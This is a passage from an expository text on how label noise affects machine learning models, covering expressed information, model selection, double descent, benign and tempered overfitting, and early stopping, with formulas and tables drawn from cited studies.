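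The table leaves out a bias that arises in real data because distant neighbours may belong to another class. Domingos tested nearest-neighbour classifiers on 30 standard datasets, drawing 100 resampled training sets from each. Going from 1 neighbour to 21 raised the average bias by 4.9 percentage points and cut the net contribution of variance by only 0.8 points. One neighbour gave the lowest error on 13 datasets and 21 neighbours on 11. Because label noise is hard to estimate, he assumed that the test labels had none, so a learner that reliably gave the correct class for a mislabelled test example counted as biased.

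### Noise that stays in the model

Many models fit every training label, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule does, yet predict much better than that rule. Nikolaou explains the difference by distinguishing the label noise a model stores from the noise it expresses in its predictions on new inputs.

He measures both in bits, the unit of entropy. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and a label with a 20% chance of being flipped carries 0.72 bits even for someone who knows the correct class. Anyone who has an interpolating model and its training inputs can recover all the labels, including the wrong ones, by running the model on the inputs. Every interpolating model must therefore contain all the randomness in its labels, which for $n$ examples is $n$ times the average entropy per label.

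Because of this, a common bound on the gap between training and test error is not useful here. The bound depends on how much information a model's parameters carry about its training set. For every interpolating model, this is at least the information in the label noise, so the bound does not shrink with more data, even for models that predict almost perfectly.

Expressed information is the entropy of the prediction at a new input over random draws of the training set. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction. With two classes it depends only on $\pi$, and is 0.72 bits when $\pi$ is 0.2. In the limit of a large training set, one nearest neighbour therefore expresses as much noise in each prediction as it stores per training label.

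Nikolaou compares interpolating models on an artificial task where he can calculate the excess risk. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and sixteen irrelevant yes-or-no features. The correct class depends on whether the informative feature's value is in the upper half. Labels are wrong 20% of the time at four of the informative feature's values and 10% at the other four, so no classifier can have an error below 15% on recorded labels. With 4,096 training examples, every interpolating model stores about 2,437 bits of label noise.

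He built one of the five models to store all its training data but have very little expressive power. It returns the recorded label for any input in the training set. For any other input, it returns the majority label among training examples with the same informative feature. The others are standard methods. A decision tree classifies by applying a series of tests to the features, a random forest combines many such trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes.

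| Model | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Table with majority vote | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

All five have a training error of 0.001, which is not zero because a few training inputs occur twice with conflicting labels. Their excess risks differ by a factor of more than 100, and expressed information ranks them correctly by excess risk. The main predictions are wrong on at most 0.04% of inputs, so almost all of the harm comes from variance.

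For one nearest neighbour, the formula gives a limit of 0.10 on this task, the average of 0.6 × 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.1. The measured value of 0.125 is higher, probably because 4,096 examples cover few of the 524,288 possible inputs. The closest example can match on the irrelevant features but differ on the informative one.

Nikolaou repeated the test with eight learners, three training set sizes and five noise levels. Across the 120 combinations, the rank correlation with excess risk was 0.96 for expressed information and 0.14 for training error. More data did not always help. At the 20% noise setting, a small neural network trained to fit every label had an excess risk of 0.051 with 256 examples and 0.075 with 4,096, and its expressed information rose as well.

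### Disagreement between models

A simple way to measure variance is to train two models on separate samples and count how often they disagree. With two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them differs from the main prediction, which happens with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. This is twice Kohavi and Wolpert's variance. Counting disagreements requires no test labels, because it only compares predictions.

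With 20% of labels flipped, two one-nearest-neighbour models disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of inputs, which equals their error rate on recorded labels. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2022 that the disagreement between two networks is close to their test error. Nikolaou shows that this holds when a model's predictions vary like fresh labels, as they do for one nearest neighbour, but fails when the predictions reflect little of the noise. In his artificial task, two random forests disagreed on 1.4% of inputs but had a test error of 15.4%, nearly all of it unavoidable. If the main predictions are right, disagreement tracks the excess risk, not the total risk.

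Jiang and colleagues trained their networks on the same data with different random starting values, a shortcut that Gupta and colleagues found underestimates variance. By that measure, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier has no variance because its training involves no randomness, yet its error in the artificial task was 27.3%.

### Choosing a model without validation labels

Nikolaou's selection rule picks the candidate with the least expressed information. To estimate this quantity from one dataset, he splits the training examples into two halves, trains a copy of each candidate on each half, and compares the copies' predictions on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because copies trained on the same wrong labels can agree on the resulting errors, which hides the variance the rule needs to measure. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation has this problem because it trains five models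 that each leave out a different fifth of the data, so four of the five train on any given wrong label.

He tested the rule on 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples each, with three kinds of artificial label noise and five random repetitions, for 225 cases in total. The six candidates were flexible models set up to fit every label. Regret is the clean test error of the chosen model minus that of the best candidate. Computing time is measured relative to holdout validation, which sets aside a fifth of the noisy training data to compare candidates.

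| Selection method | Average regret (percentage points) | Best candidate chosen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | 1.36 | 156 of 225 | 1.00 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 164 | 1.24 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 177 | 4.99 |
| Least expressed information, two halves | 0.55 | 181 | 1.25 |
| Least expressed information, five overlapping folds | 1.01 | 173 | 5.05 |

The rule has 60% less regret than holdout validation, a gain of 0.8 percentage points, and it matches five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. Validation is less reliable because it has few labels and some of them are wrong. An error rate of 30% measured on 100 labels has a standard error of 4.6 points, which can easily exceed the gap between two good candidates. Unlabelled inputs are usually cheaper to collect and have no label errors.

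The rule works only if the candidates' main predictions are right. A classifier that calls every mango good shows no variance, because no training set changes its answer. When Nikolaou added simpler models to the pool, bringing the total to 19, the regret of the two-halves rule rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Restricting the choice to candidates that fit the training labels lowered it only to 4.6. With noisy labels, this filter removed the best candidate in 85% of cases because that candidate did not fit all the labels.

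Noise that flips one class more often than the other causes a failure even among flexible models. One setting for the two-class datasets flipped 40% of the labels in class 0 and 5% of those in class 1. The recorded label is then more likely to be class 1 than class 0 wherever the clean probability of class 1 is above 18%. Every good learner learns this shifted threshold, so the copies agree on the same wrong answers. Under this kind of noise, the rule had a regret of 1.21 points, compared with 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation. Validation on equally noisy labels cannot detect the shift either.

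Nikolaou tries to estimate the missing bias by comparing each candidate with the majority vote of the whole pool. This lowered the average regret to 0.33 points when the candidates were the six flexible models. With all 19 models, the average regret was 2.2 points, slightly worse than with five-fold cross-validation. The best method for this mixed pool was cross-validation with the validation error corrected by an estimated transition matrix, which had a regret of 1.5 points. Almost all of its gain over ordinary cross-validation came from asymmetric noise, since symmetric noise does not reorder the candidates.

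## Model size: what happens when every noisy label is fitted

With 100 examples, label noise adds about 90 times as much variance to a least squares fit with 90 parameters as to one with 10. The formula behind that comparison no longer applies once there are as many parameters as examples. Models with far more parameters than examples often predict better again, even though they fit every wrong label. In this pattern, called double descent, test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit all its training labels.

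Double descent is compatible with the split into noise, bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, attributes it largely to variance, which can grow sharply near the threshold and shrink again beyond it. Larger models don't always predict better, because the curve also depends on the noise, the strength of the signal, the features and the training method.

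### Least squares past the threshold

When a least squares model has more parameters than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every label exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent reaches this fit if all coefficients start at zero, and ridge regression approaches it as the penalty on large coefficients shrinks to zero.

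Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated its error. In their simplest case, the features are independent with a variance of 1, the squares of the true coefficients add up to $r^2$, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\gamma$ for the number of parameters per example. As both numbers grow with $\gamma$ fixed, the excess risk approaches

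$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;\;\text{if } \gamma<1, \qquad\qquad r^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} \;\;\text{if } \gamma>1$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the variance that label noise adds, and the term with $r^2$ is the squared bias.

| Parameters per example ($\gamma$) | Variance from noise | Squared bias | Excess risk if $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
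| 0.5 | $\sigma^2$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | $9\sigma^2$ | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | $10\sigma^2$ | $0.09\,r^2$ | 10.45 |
| 5 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | $0.8\,r^2$ | 4.25 |

With five parameters per example ($\gamma = 5$), the model fits every noisy label, yet the noise adds only a quarter as much variance as it does with half a parameter per example. But the second descent doesn't lead to a good model here, because the excess risk at $\gamma = 5$ is only slightly below 5, the excess risk of always predicting zero. The lowest risk beyond the threshold is 3.47, at about 1.8 parameters per example. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, an interpolating fit is always worse than predicting zero.

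These figures are for fixed training inputs. If the inputs also vary and are normally distributed, then above the threshold the average fitted coefficient is the true coefficient divided by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=5$, the $0.8\,r^2$ then splits into $0.64\,r^2$ of squared bias and $0.16\,r^2$ of variance.

### Why the peak is at the threshold

A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose two training inputs have the feature values (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A model with two coefficients can fit both labels in exactly one way. The inputs differ only in the second feature, by 0.1, so its coefficient must be ten times the difference between the labels. Label noise therefore gives this coefficient a variance of $200\sigma^2$. For new inputs whose features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise in both coefficients adds a total of $201\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error.

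Adding a third feature, with the value 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, reduces the variance due to noise from $201\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2$, although the model still fits both labels exactly. In the minimum-norm fit, the new feature can account for most of the difference between the labels with only a small coefficient.

In general, this variance is $\sigma^2\sum_j 1/s_j^2$, where the $s_j$ are the singular values of the table of training inputs and measure how far the inputs spread along each main direction. Near the threshold, the table is nearly square and some direction almost always has very little spread, so fitting the noise along it takes huge coefficients. A model below the threshold cannot reproduce all the noise, and far above the threshold every direction has plenty of spread.

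Extra features also dilute the noise. Take a single training example with $p$ features, each equal to 1 or −1 at random, and a label with noise $\varepsilon$. To fit the noise, the minimum-norm solution adds $\varepsilon/p$ times each feature's value to that feature's coefficient. On the training input, the $p$ contributions to the prediction add up to $\varepsilon$, so the fit is perfect. On a new input with different random signs, most of them cancel, leaving a variance of $\sigma^2/p$. The signal is diluted too. If only one feature matters and its true coefficient is $\beta$, the fit gives it $\beta/p$ and spreads the rest over irrelevant features, so the bias grows as features are added.

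Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated this with 50 training examples and up to 5,000 features, 20 of them relevant, after adding 100 to the labels of 10% to 50% of the examples. Test error on clean labels peaked at 50 features, then fell steadily until, at 5,000 features, it was comparable to that of a model trained on clean labels. But by the formula above, a fit with 100 parameters per example loses 99% of the signal, so both models predict close to zero everywhere. With clean labels and a strong signal, 20 features gave the lowest error.

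The recovery also depended on the features having a mean of zero. When their mean was 5, the error after the peak stayed about as high as it had been for small models. This is probably because adding 100 to some labels raises the average label, and features with a nonzero mean let the model reproduce that shift. Its predictions are then biased relative to the correct labels, and adding features does not reduce this bias.

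### Measurements in neural networks

A neural network also learns its features, so the least squares formula may not apply to it. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance directly in ResNet34, a standard image network. They varied its width, the number of filters in each layer, from an eighth to four times the usual value. At each width, they randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images in half three times, and each time trained one network on each half with squared error.

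As the networks became wider, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Because the bias was much larger than the variance, the test error decreased with width, without double descent. Bias and variance followed the same patterns for other architectures, for MNIST and for cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the variance was large enough to make the total loss rise before it fell.

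They then added label noise in a smaller experiment, with 10,000 images per network and a single random division of the data. Each label had a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random class, which left about 9% or 18% of labels wrong. The noise raised the peak in variance enough to outweigh the falling bias, so the test error now showed double descent.

In a simplified model from the same paper, variance rises and then falls as the network gets wider, even without wrong labels. The model is a two-layer linear network with a fixed, random first layer, trained on noiseless labels with far more examples than input dimensions. Let $g$ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions. Without a weight penalty, and with errors scaled so that always predicting zero has error 1, the squared bias is $(1-g)^2$ and the variance is $g(1-g)$ for $g$ up to 1. A narrow network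 can use only some directions of the input, and these depend on the random first layer. The variance peaks at 0.25 when $g$ is one half, while the total error, $1-g$, falls steadily to 0 at $g = 1$. Label noise adds to the variance that the random first layer already causes.

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that 10% and 20% label noise on CIFAR-10 raised the peak and shifted it towards larger networks. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so the network needs more parameters to fit every training example.

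*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that small image networks, below the threshold, fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and almost none of the mislabelled ones. The largest networks, above the threshold, predicted the wrong label confidently at each mislabelled image and smoothly around it. The smoothness that comes with size therefore makes predictions worse near mislabelled images, even when the average test error has improved.

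### Arithmetic with wrong answers

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on photographs has learned a general rule or only matches new images to similar ones in its training set. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a task with a known rule, addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones, and measured accuracy against the correct answers for the other half.

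Double descent appeared with every reported activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit), noise rate and optimiser. It also appeared for other operations, such as multiplication. Beyond the threshold, widening the network never lowered test accuracy, up to the largest width tested, 4,097 units. With some activation functions, accuracy levelled off early. A stronger weight penalty moved the threshold to wider networks because it reduces what a network of a given size can fit.

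The wide networks also had a lower cross-entropy on the test pairs. Networks below the threshold often predicted the right answer even for training pairs with wrong labels, but with low confidence, as expected of a model close to the conditional distribution of the noisy labels. Networks that fitted the wrong labels exactly were more confident on new pairs.

Liu and Lu also examined the weights of networks trained on data with 80% wrong answers. In this task, a unit's weights vary periodically with the input number, with one dominant frequency. When Liu and Lu kept only that frequency in each unit and deleted the rest, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The deleted part mostly reproduced the wrong answers and contributed little to correct ones. The networks had therefore learned the rule, but the part that fitted the noise interfered with their answers on new inputs. In Nikolaou's terms,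 the networks expressed the noise as well as storing it.

More width can help only if the network can fit the wrong answers. Some of the networks used the same weights for both numbers, so they always gave the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. They could not fit both labels when the two sums had different wrong labels, and their accuracy did not change steadily with size.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

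So far the number of examples has stayed fixed while the model grew. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts interpolating methods into three types by the limit of their expected risk as the training set grows indefinitely and the share of wrong labels stays the same. In the table, $K$ is the number of classes, all equally common.

| Class | Limit in regression | Limit in classification | Example |
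|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lowest possible risk | Lowest possible error | Nearest neighbours, with the number of neighbours growing like $\log n$ |
| Tempered | Higher but finite | Higher, but below $1-1/K$ | One nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | $1-1/K$, the same as guessing | Least squares with as many parameters as examples |

The definitions apply to any method, so the first example doesn't need to interpolate. Least squares with independent, equally strong features is tempered when $\gamma$ stays at 5, because noise adds $0.25\sigma^2$ however many examples there are. If $\gamma$ instead grows with the data, that variance goes to zero but the bias rises to $r^2$, so an interpolating fit with these features can remove the effect of noise only by failing to learn the signal.

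### Hiding noise in weak directions

The minimum-norm fit can separate the signal from the noise if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in very many others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found when this fit is nearly optimal. There must be far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak directions than examples, with variances that are not too unequal. The total variance over all directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit will distort the signal.

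Let $k$ be the number of strong directions and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the variances of the inputs along the weak ones. Bartlett and colleagues measure the weak directions by an effective rank,

$$R = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \cdots)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \cdots}$$

This equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. Up to constant factors, label noise adds

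$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

The $k/n$ term is the usual error from estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ examples. The $n/R$ term is the error from fitting the remaining noise exactly, and it shrinks when the noise is spread over more weak directions.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with a variance of 1 that carry the whole signal, and 100,000 weak directions with a variance of 0.0001. The ratio of strong directions to examples and the ratio of examples to weak directions are both 0.01, so the noise adds about $0.02\sigma^2$ to the test error. The noise does almost no harm in the weak directions because new inputs hardly vary along them. The weak directions also act like a mild ridge penalty on the strong ones, shrinking their coefficients to about 99% of the correct values, so the squared bias is about 0.01% of the signal. If all the directions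 had the same variance, the fit would lose about 99% of the signal.

Such a pattern is easiest to get when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution of inputs, Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting requires the variances to shrink just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The choice of fit also matters, and most of this theory concerns the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of measuring the size of the coefficients. It finds that when the fit has the smallest sum of absolute values, normally distributed inputs can behave very differently from others.

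Kernel regression shows the intermediate cases clearly. It predicts from the similarity between inputs, and without a penalty it is equivalent to a minimum-norm fit on features derived from the similarity measure, often infinitely many. Mallinar and colleagues show that if the variance of the $i$-th feature shrinks like $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the expected loss approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$. The excess is then $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$, so the overfitting is tempered. If the variances shrink faster than any power of $1/i$, as with the Gaussian kernel, the overfitting is catastrophic. For the Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional inputs, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$, so the excess is $\sigma^2/d$, which is smaller in higher dimensions.

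The formula approximates the features as independent normal variables, so its constants may not be exact. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, it gives an excess of $\sigma^2$. But with dense data, that kernel joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A prediction at a fraction $t$ of the way between two points weights their labels by $1-t$ and $t$, and the average of $(1-t)^2+t^2$ is 2/3. The excess is therefore $0.67\sigma^2$, so the overfitting is still tempered.

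### Networks that fit wrong labels

To find which kind of overfitting neural networks show, Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, varying the share of flipped labels and the amount of data. Test error rose with the noise and, as the training set grew, settled above the best possible error, which is tempered overfitting. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually lowered accuracy by about one point, as it does for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Even when every input had the same correct label, a small network that fitted a few wrong labels did not learn to always predict the correct one.

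Their datasets were of moderate size, and later experiments with larger networks look more favourable. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, complex image networks reached their best test performance after fitting all the random labels. In its main test, the task was about cats and dogs but the random labels were all on photographs of cars, so the noise was in a separate part of the data.

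Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the influence of the training method by analysing a network drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit the training labels. If a much smaller network can represent the true function, the random network still generalises. The small network can be extended into the large one in so many ways that most settings that fit the data behave like it. To cover wrong labels, they add a narrow spike to the small network for each corrupted label. When a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted and the network has width $W$, the error is at most about $W\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. This upper limit is of the tempered kind, but it grows with width, so it cannot show that wider networks resist noise better.

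### Smooth functions spread the harm

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that benign overfitting is impossible for a broad family of smooth functions, those whose derivatives up to a certain order are limited in average size. They measure the size of a function and its derivatives together with a single number, the norm, which is smaller for smoother functions. They prove that if a function fits all the noisy labels and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess risk stays above a fixed positive level, no matter how much data there is.

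The proof is geometric. Suppose the inputs fill some region. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the examples lie closer together, and each has a neighbourhood of volume proportional to $1/n$. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the true value immediately, so it is wrong in a fixed share of that neighbourhood. The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to $n$, so the total volume where the function is wrong doesn't shrink.

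This argument might not apply to a function with much narrower spikes, but such a function would need a much larger norm, and the lower limit on the risk weakens as larger norms are allowed. The theorem also covers only a limited range of smoothness. With ten measurements per input and the usual squared averages, it applies to functions with six or seven limited derivatives. It also requires the dimension to stay fixed. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks trained on $n$ examples of a constant label with random flips overfit benignly if the dimension is greater than roughly $n^2\log n$. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million measurements per input.

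### When extra width makes things worse

With enough noise, the second descent can end in another rise, which Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) call the final ascent in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. They added label noise to Yang and colleagues' linear network with a random first layer and separated the variance caused by the noise from the rest. As the network widens, the rest of the variance rises and then falls, but in the limit of many examples per input dimension, the variance caused by noise keeps rising.

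Let $\kappa$ be the noise variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of examples per input dimension. Without a weight penalty, noise adds $\kappa g$ to the error until $g$ reaches 1, and $\kappa$ after that. The total error for $g \le 1$ is $1-g+\kappa g$. Each extra hidden unit in this range fits more of the signal and more of the noise, so widening the network helps if $\kappa$ is below 1 and hurts if it is above 1.

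Beyond $g=1$, extra hidden units don't let this network compute any new functions, because a linear network of any width can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. In simulations with 10,000 hidden units and a small penalty, noise added $0.33\sigma^2$ with four examples per input dimension and $1.0\sigma^2$ with two, the same as ordinary least squares on the raw inputs. In Hastie and colleagues' setting, new features add directions that dilute the noise, but here the number of directions stays the same.

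The final ascent is clearer with a weight penalty. A wide network can spread the same function over more, smaller weights, so a fixed penalty constrains it less than it constrains a narrow one. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a suitable width with a fairly strong penalty reduces the error to about a third, but the error climbs back towards 0.5 as the network widens further and the penalty loses its effect. Raising the penalty in proportion to the width would prevent this in the linear model.

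Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test loss of ResNet34 showed ordinary double descent with the smaller of two weight penalties and a final ascent with the larger one. With 60% noise, the ascent appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the images but not on a fifth. On the full training set, 30% asymmetric noise was enough to make the test loss rise again, while 40% symmetric noise was not. With a training method designed to resist wrong labels, the ascent appeared at a lower rate of symmetric noise than with ordinary training, because the method lowered the loss more at intermediate widths than at large ones.

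## Training time: stopping before the noise is fitted

Training a neural network takes many passes through the training set, called epochs, and the network often predicts new examples best before the last epoch. Early stopping means ending training at that point or going back to a copy saved then. The network keeps all its parameters, but a short run uses only part of the flexibility they give it. Training time therefore acts much like model size below the interpolation threshold, and for least squares one can calculate the effect exactly.

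### One direction of the input

Suppose a least squares model has $n$ training examples and starts with all its coefficients at zero. Gradient descent then moves the coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. If we choose the axes so that the measurements are uncorrelated, each direction can be treated separately. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one direction, meaning the average squared size of the inputs along it, $\beta$ the true weight and $\hat w$ the weight that least squares would give. With very small steps, the weight $w$ after training time $t$ follows

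$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(\hat w - w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t) = \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)\hat w$$

Label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ gives $\hat w$ a variance of $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$ around $\beta$. The direction adds $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}(w-\beta)^2$ to the squared error of the predictions, measured at the training inputs against the mean of the recorded labels. This works out as

$$\underbrace{\lambda\beta^2 e^{-2\lambda t}}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

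The bias comes from the part of the true weight that the model has not learned yet, and it falls with time. The variance comes from the noise the model has fitted, and it rises to the least squares value of $\sigma^2/n$ per direction. A model with 100 equally strong directions that stops at $\lambda t = 1$ has about the same variance as a fully trained model with 40 such directions.

To find the best stopping time, write $u$ for $e^{-\lambda t}$. The derivative of $\lambda\beta^2u^2 + (\sigma^2/n)(1-u)^2$ is zero when $u$ equals $\sigma^2/n$ divided by $\lambda\beta^2+\sigma^2/n$, which gives

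$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(1+\frac{n\lambda\beta^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{lowest error} = \frac{\lambda\beta^2\cdot\sigma^2/n}{\lambda\beta^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

The table follows one direction with $\lambda\beta^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2/n = 0.25$.

| $\lambda t$ | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.039 | 0.407 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.235 |
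| 1.61 (best) | 0.040 | 0.160 | **0.200** |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| No stopping | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Stopping at the best time removes a fifth of the final error. If $\sigma^2/n$ were 1, the best time would be $\lambda t = 0.69$, and stopping then would halve the final error. If it were 0.01, stopping at the best time would remove only 1%. More wrong labels therefore make the best stopping time earlier and the reduction in error larger, while more training examples do the opposite.

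All of a model's directions are trained for the same time, but the model learns strong directions faster than weak ones. Suppose one direction of strength 1 carries the whole signal, with $\lambda\beta^2 = 1$, and 100 directions of strength 0.01 carry none, while $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.01. At $t=4$, the model has learned 98% of the true weight but only 4% of the noise in the weak directions, and its total error is 0.012. Without stopping, the error would be 1.01. If the signal lay along one of the weak directions instead, 92% of its squared bias would remain at $t=4$. Early stopping therefore works when the signal lies in directions the model learns quickly.

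### What networks learn first

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the order of learning on MNIST. They added symmetric label noise at several rates and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images still given the correct digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Half of wrong labels memorised | Wrong labels memorised by epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
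|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | Epoch 18 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | Epoch 20 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | Epoch 21 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | Epoch 23 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked at about that time, several epochs before memorisation became substantial around epoch 10 to 12. By epoch 200, test accuracy had fallen almost to the share of correct labels in the training set, which is roughly what a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would get by copying the training labels. When there were no wrong labels, test accuracy peaked at 98.6% and ended at 98.5%, so long training did almost no harm by itself.

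The order is less clear-cut when the errors follow a pattern. With pair-flip noise that changed 40% of labels to the next digit, the networks already reproduced 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated that 19% would have matched even if the predictions had not depended on which images were mislabelled. The networks had learned early to confuse each digit with the next, and they memorised individual labels later, as with symmetric noise.

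### Why correct labels win at first

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that this order appears in a simplified setting, where a two-layer convolutional network learns two classes from data with some labels flipped. Each input has two patches. One holds a fixed pattern whose sign depends on the class, and the other holds random numbers unrelated to the class, like the animal and the background in a photo. The network applies the same weights to each patch.

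The weights contain the shared pattern with coefficient $\gamma$ and the background of each training example $i$ with coefficient $\rho_i$. The network's score for the recorded label is roughly $\gamma+\rho_i$ if the label is correct and $\rho_i-\gamma$ if it is wrong, because the pattern then counts against the recorded label.

At first, all examples have a similar influence on the weights. The correctly labelled majority raises $\gamma$ and the mislabelled minority lowers it, so $\gamma$ grows overall. Only one example raises each $\rho_i$. At the end of this first stage, $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho_i$, and the network assigns every training example, including the mislabelled ones, to its correct class.

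An example's influence shrinks as its loss falls. The network already fits the correctly labelled examples, so the mislabelled ones now have the most influence. Their background coefficients grow until many exceed $\gamma$, and the network starts to reproduce their wrong labels. Han and colleagues prove that, once the training loss is very small, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, which is 10% when 20% of the labels in each class are flipped. If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions per example grows.

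The lower limit on the error depends on an unusual test set, in which each background is a training background with fresh random numbers added. The model then tends to misclassify an animal shown against a mislabelled example's background. The theorem also requires more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. Unrelated random backgrounds barely overlap in so many dimensions, so the memorised backgrounds should do little harm when the test backgrounds are entirely new.

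They also trained a standard deep image network to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped. The network's accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their recorded labels, first fell and then rose to 100%, as the theory predicts. Its test accuracy stayed below that of the same network trained on correct labels. The theory covers only random flips and a two-layer network, so it doesn't explain why deeper networks behave the same way.

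### Choosing when to stop

The formula for $t^*$ depends on the true weight and the noise variance, which practitioners don't know, so they usually watch accuracy on held-back data. Toner and Storkey tested whether this works when the held-back labels are as noisy as the training labels. They stopped training when accuracy on these noisy labels had not improved for ten epochs, then went back to the best saved network. On ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, they compared this method with using correct held-back labels and with training for the full 100 to 150 epochs.

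Using accuracy on noisy labels to decide when to stop training did as well as using correct labels, within the spread between runs, in 93% of cases, and it beat full training in 75%. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, test accuracy was 88.4% when stopping with noisy labels, 88.3% with correct labels and 34.2% with no stopping. This is expected for symmetric noise, because noisy accuracy then rises linearly with clean accuracy. The method also worked for other kinds of noise, which Toner and Storkey's theory doesn't explain. On the dataset with 42% pair-flip noise, where choosing by noisy accuracy gave a poor depth for decision trees, a neural network's noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. The method fails once the most common label is wrong. On MNIST with asymmetric noise, that happens above a noise rate of 33%, and the two ways of stopping gave different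 results as soon as the noise passed that rate.

Training can also stop too early. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise and a loss designed to resist wrong labels, full training reached 64.8% accuracy, while early stopping based on noisy held-out labels reached 58.0%. Early stopping based on correct held-out labels still reached only 62.7%, so part of the problem was probably that ten epochs was too short a wait for improvement.

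Choosing when to stop training is harder without held-back labels. Baygorrea and Gomes found that waiting until the training loss levelled off, or training to the end, lowered test accuracy by 12 to 66 percentage points. They also tried stopping at the peak of a measure that is zero both when the predictions are certain and when they are spread evenly over the classes. When up to 40% of labels were wrong, this worked about as well as established rules. With 60% or more wrong, the peak came only after the networks had started to memorise wrong labels, and the losses in accuracy were much larger.

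### Networks that do best at the end

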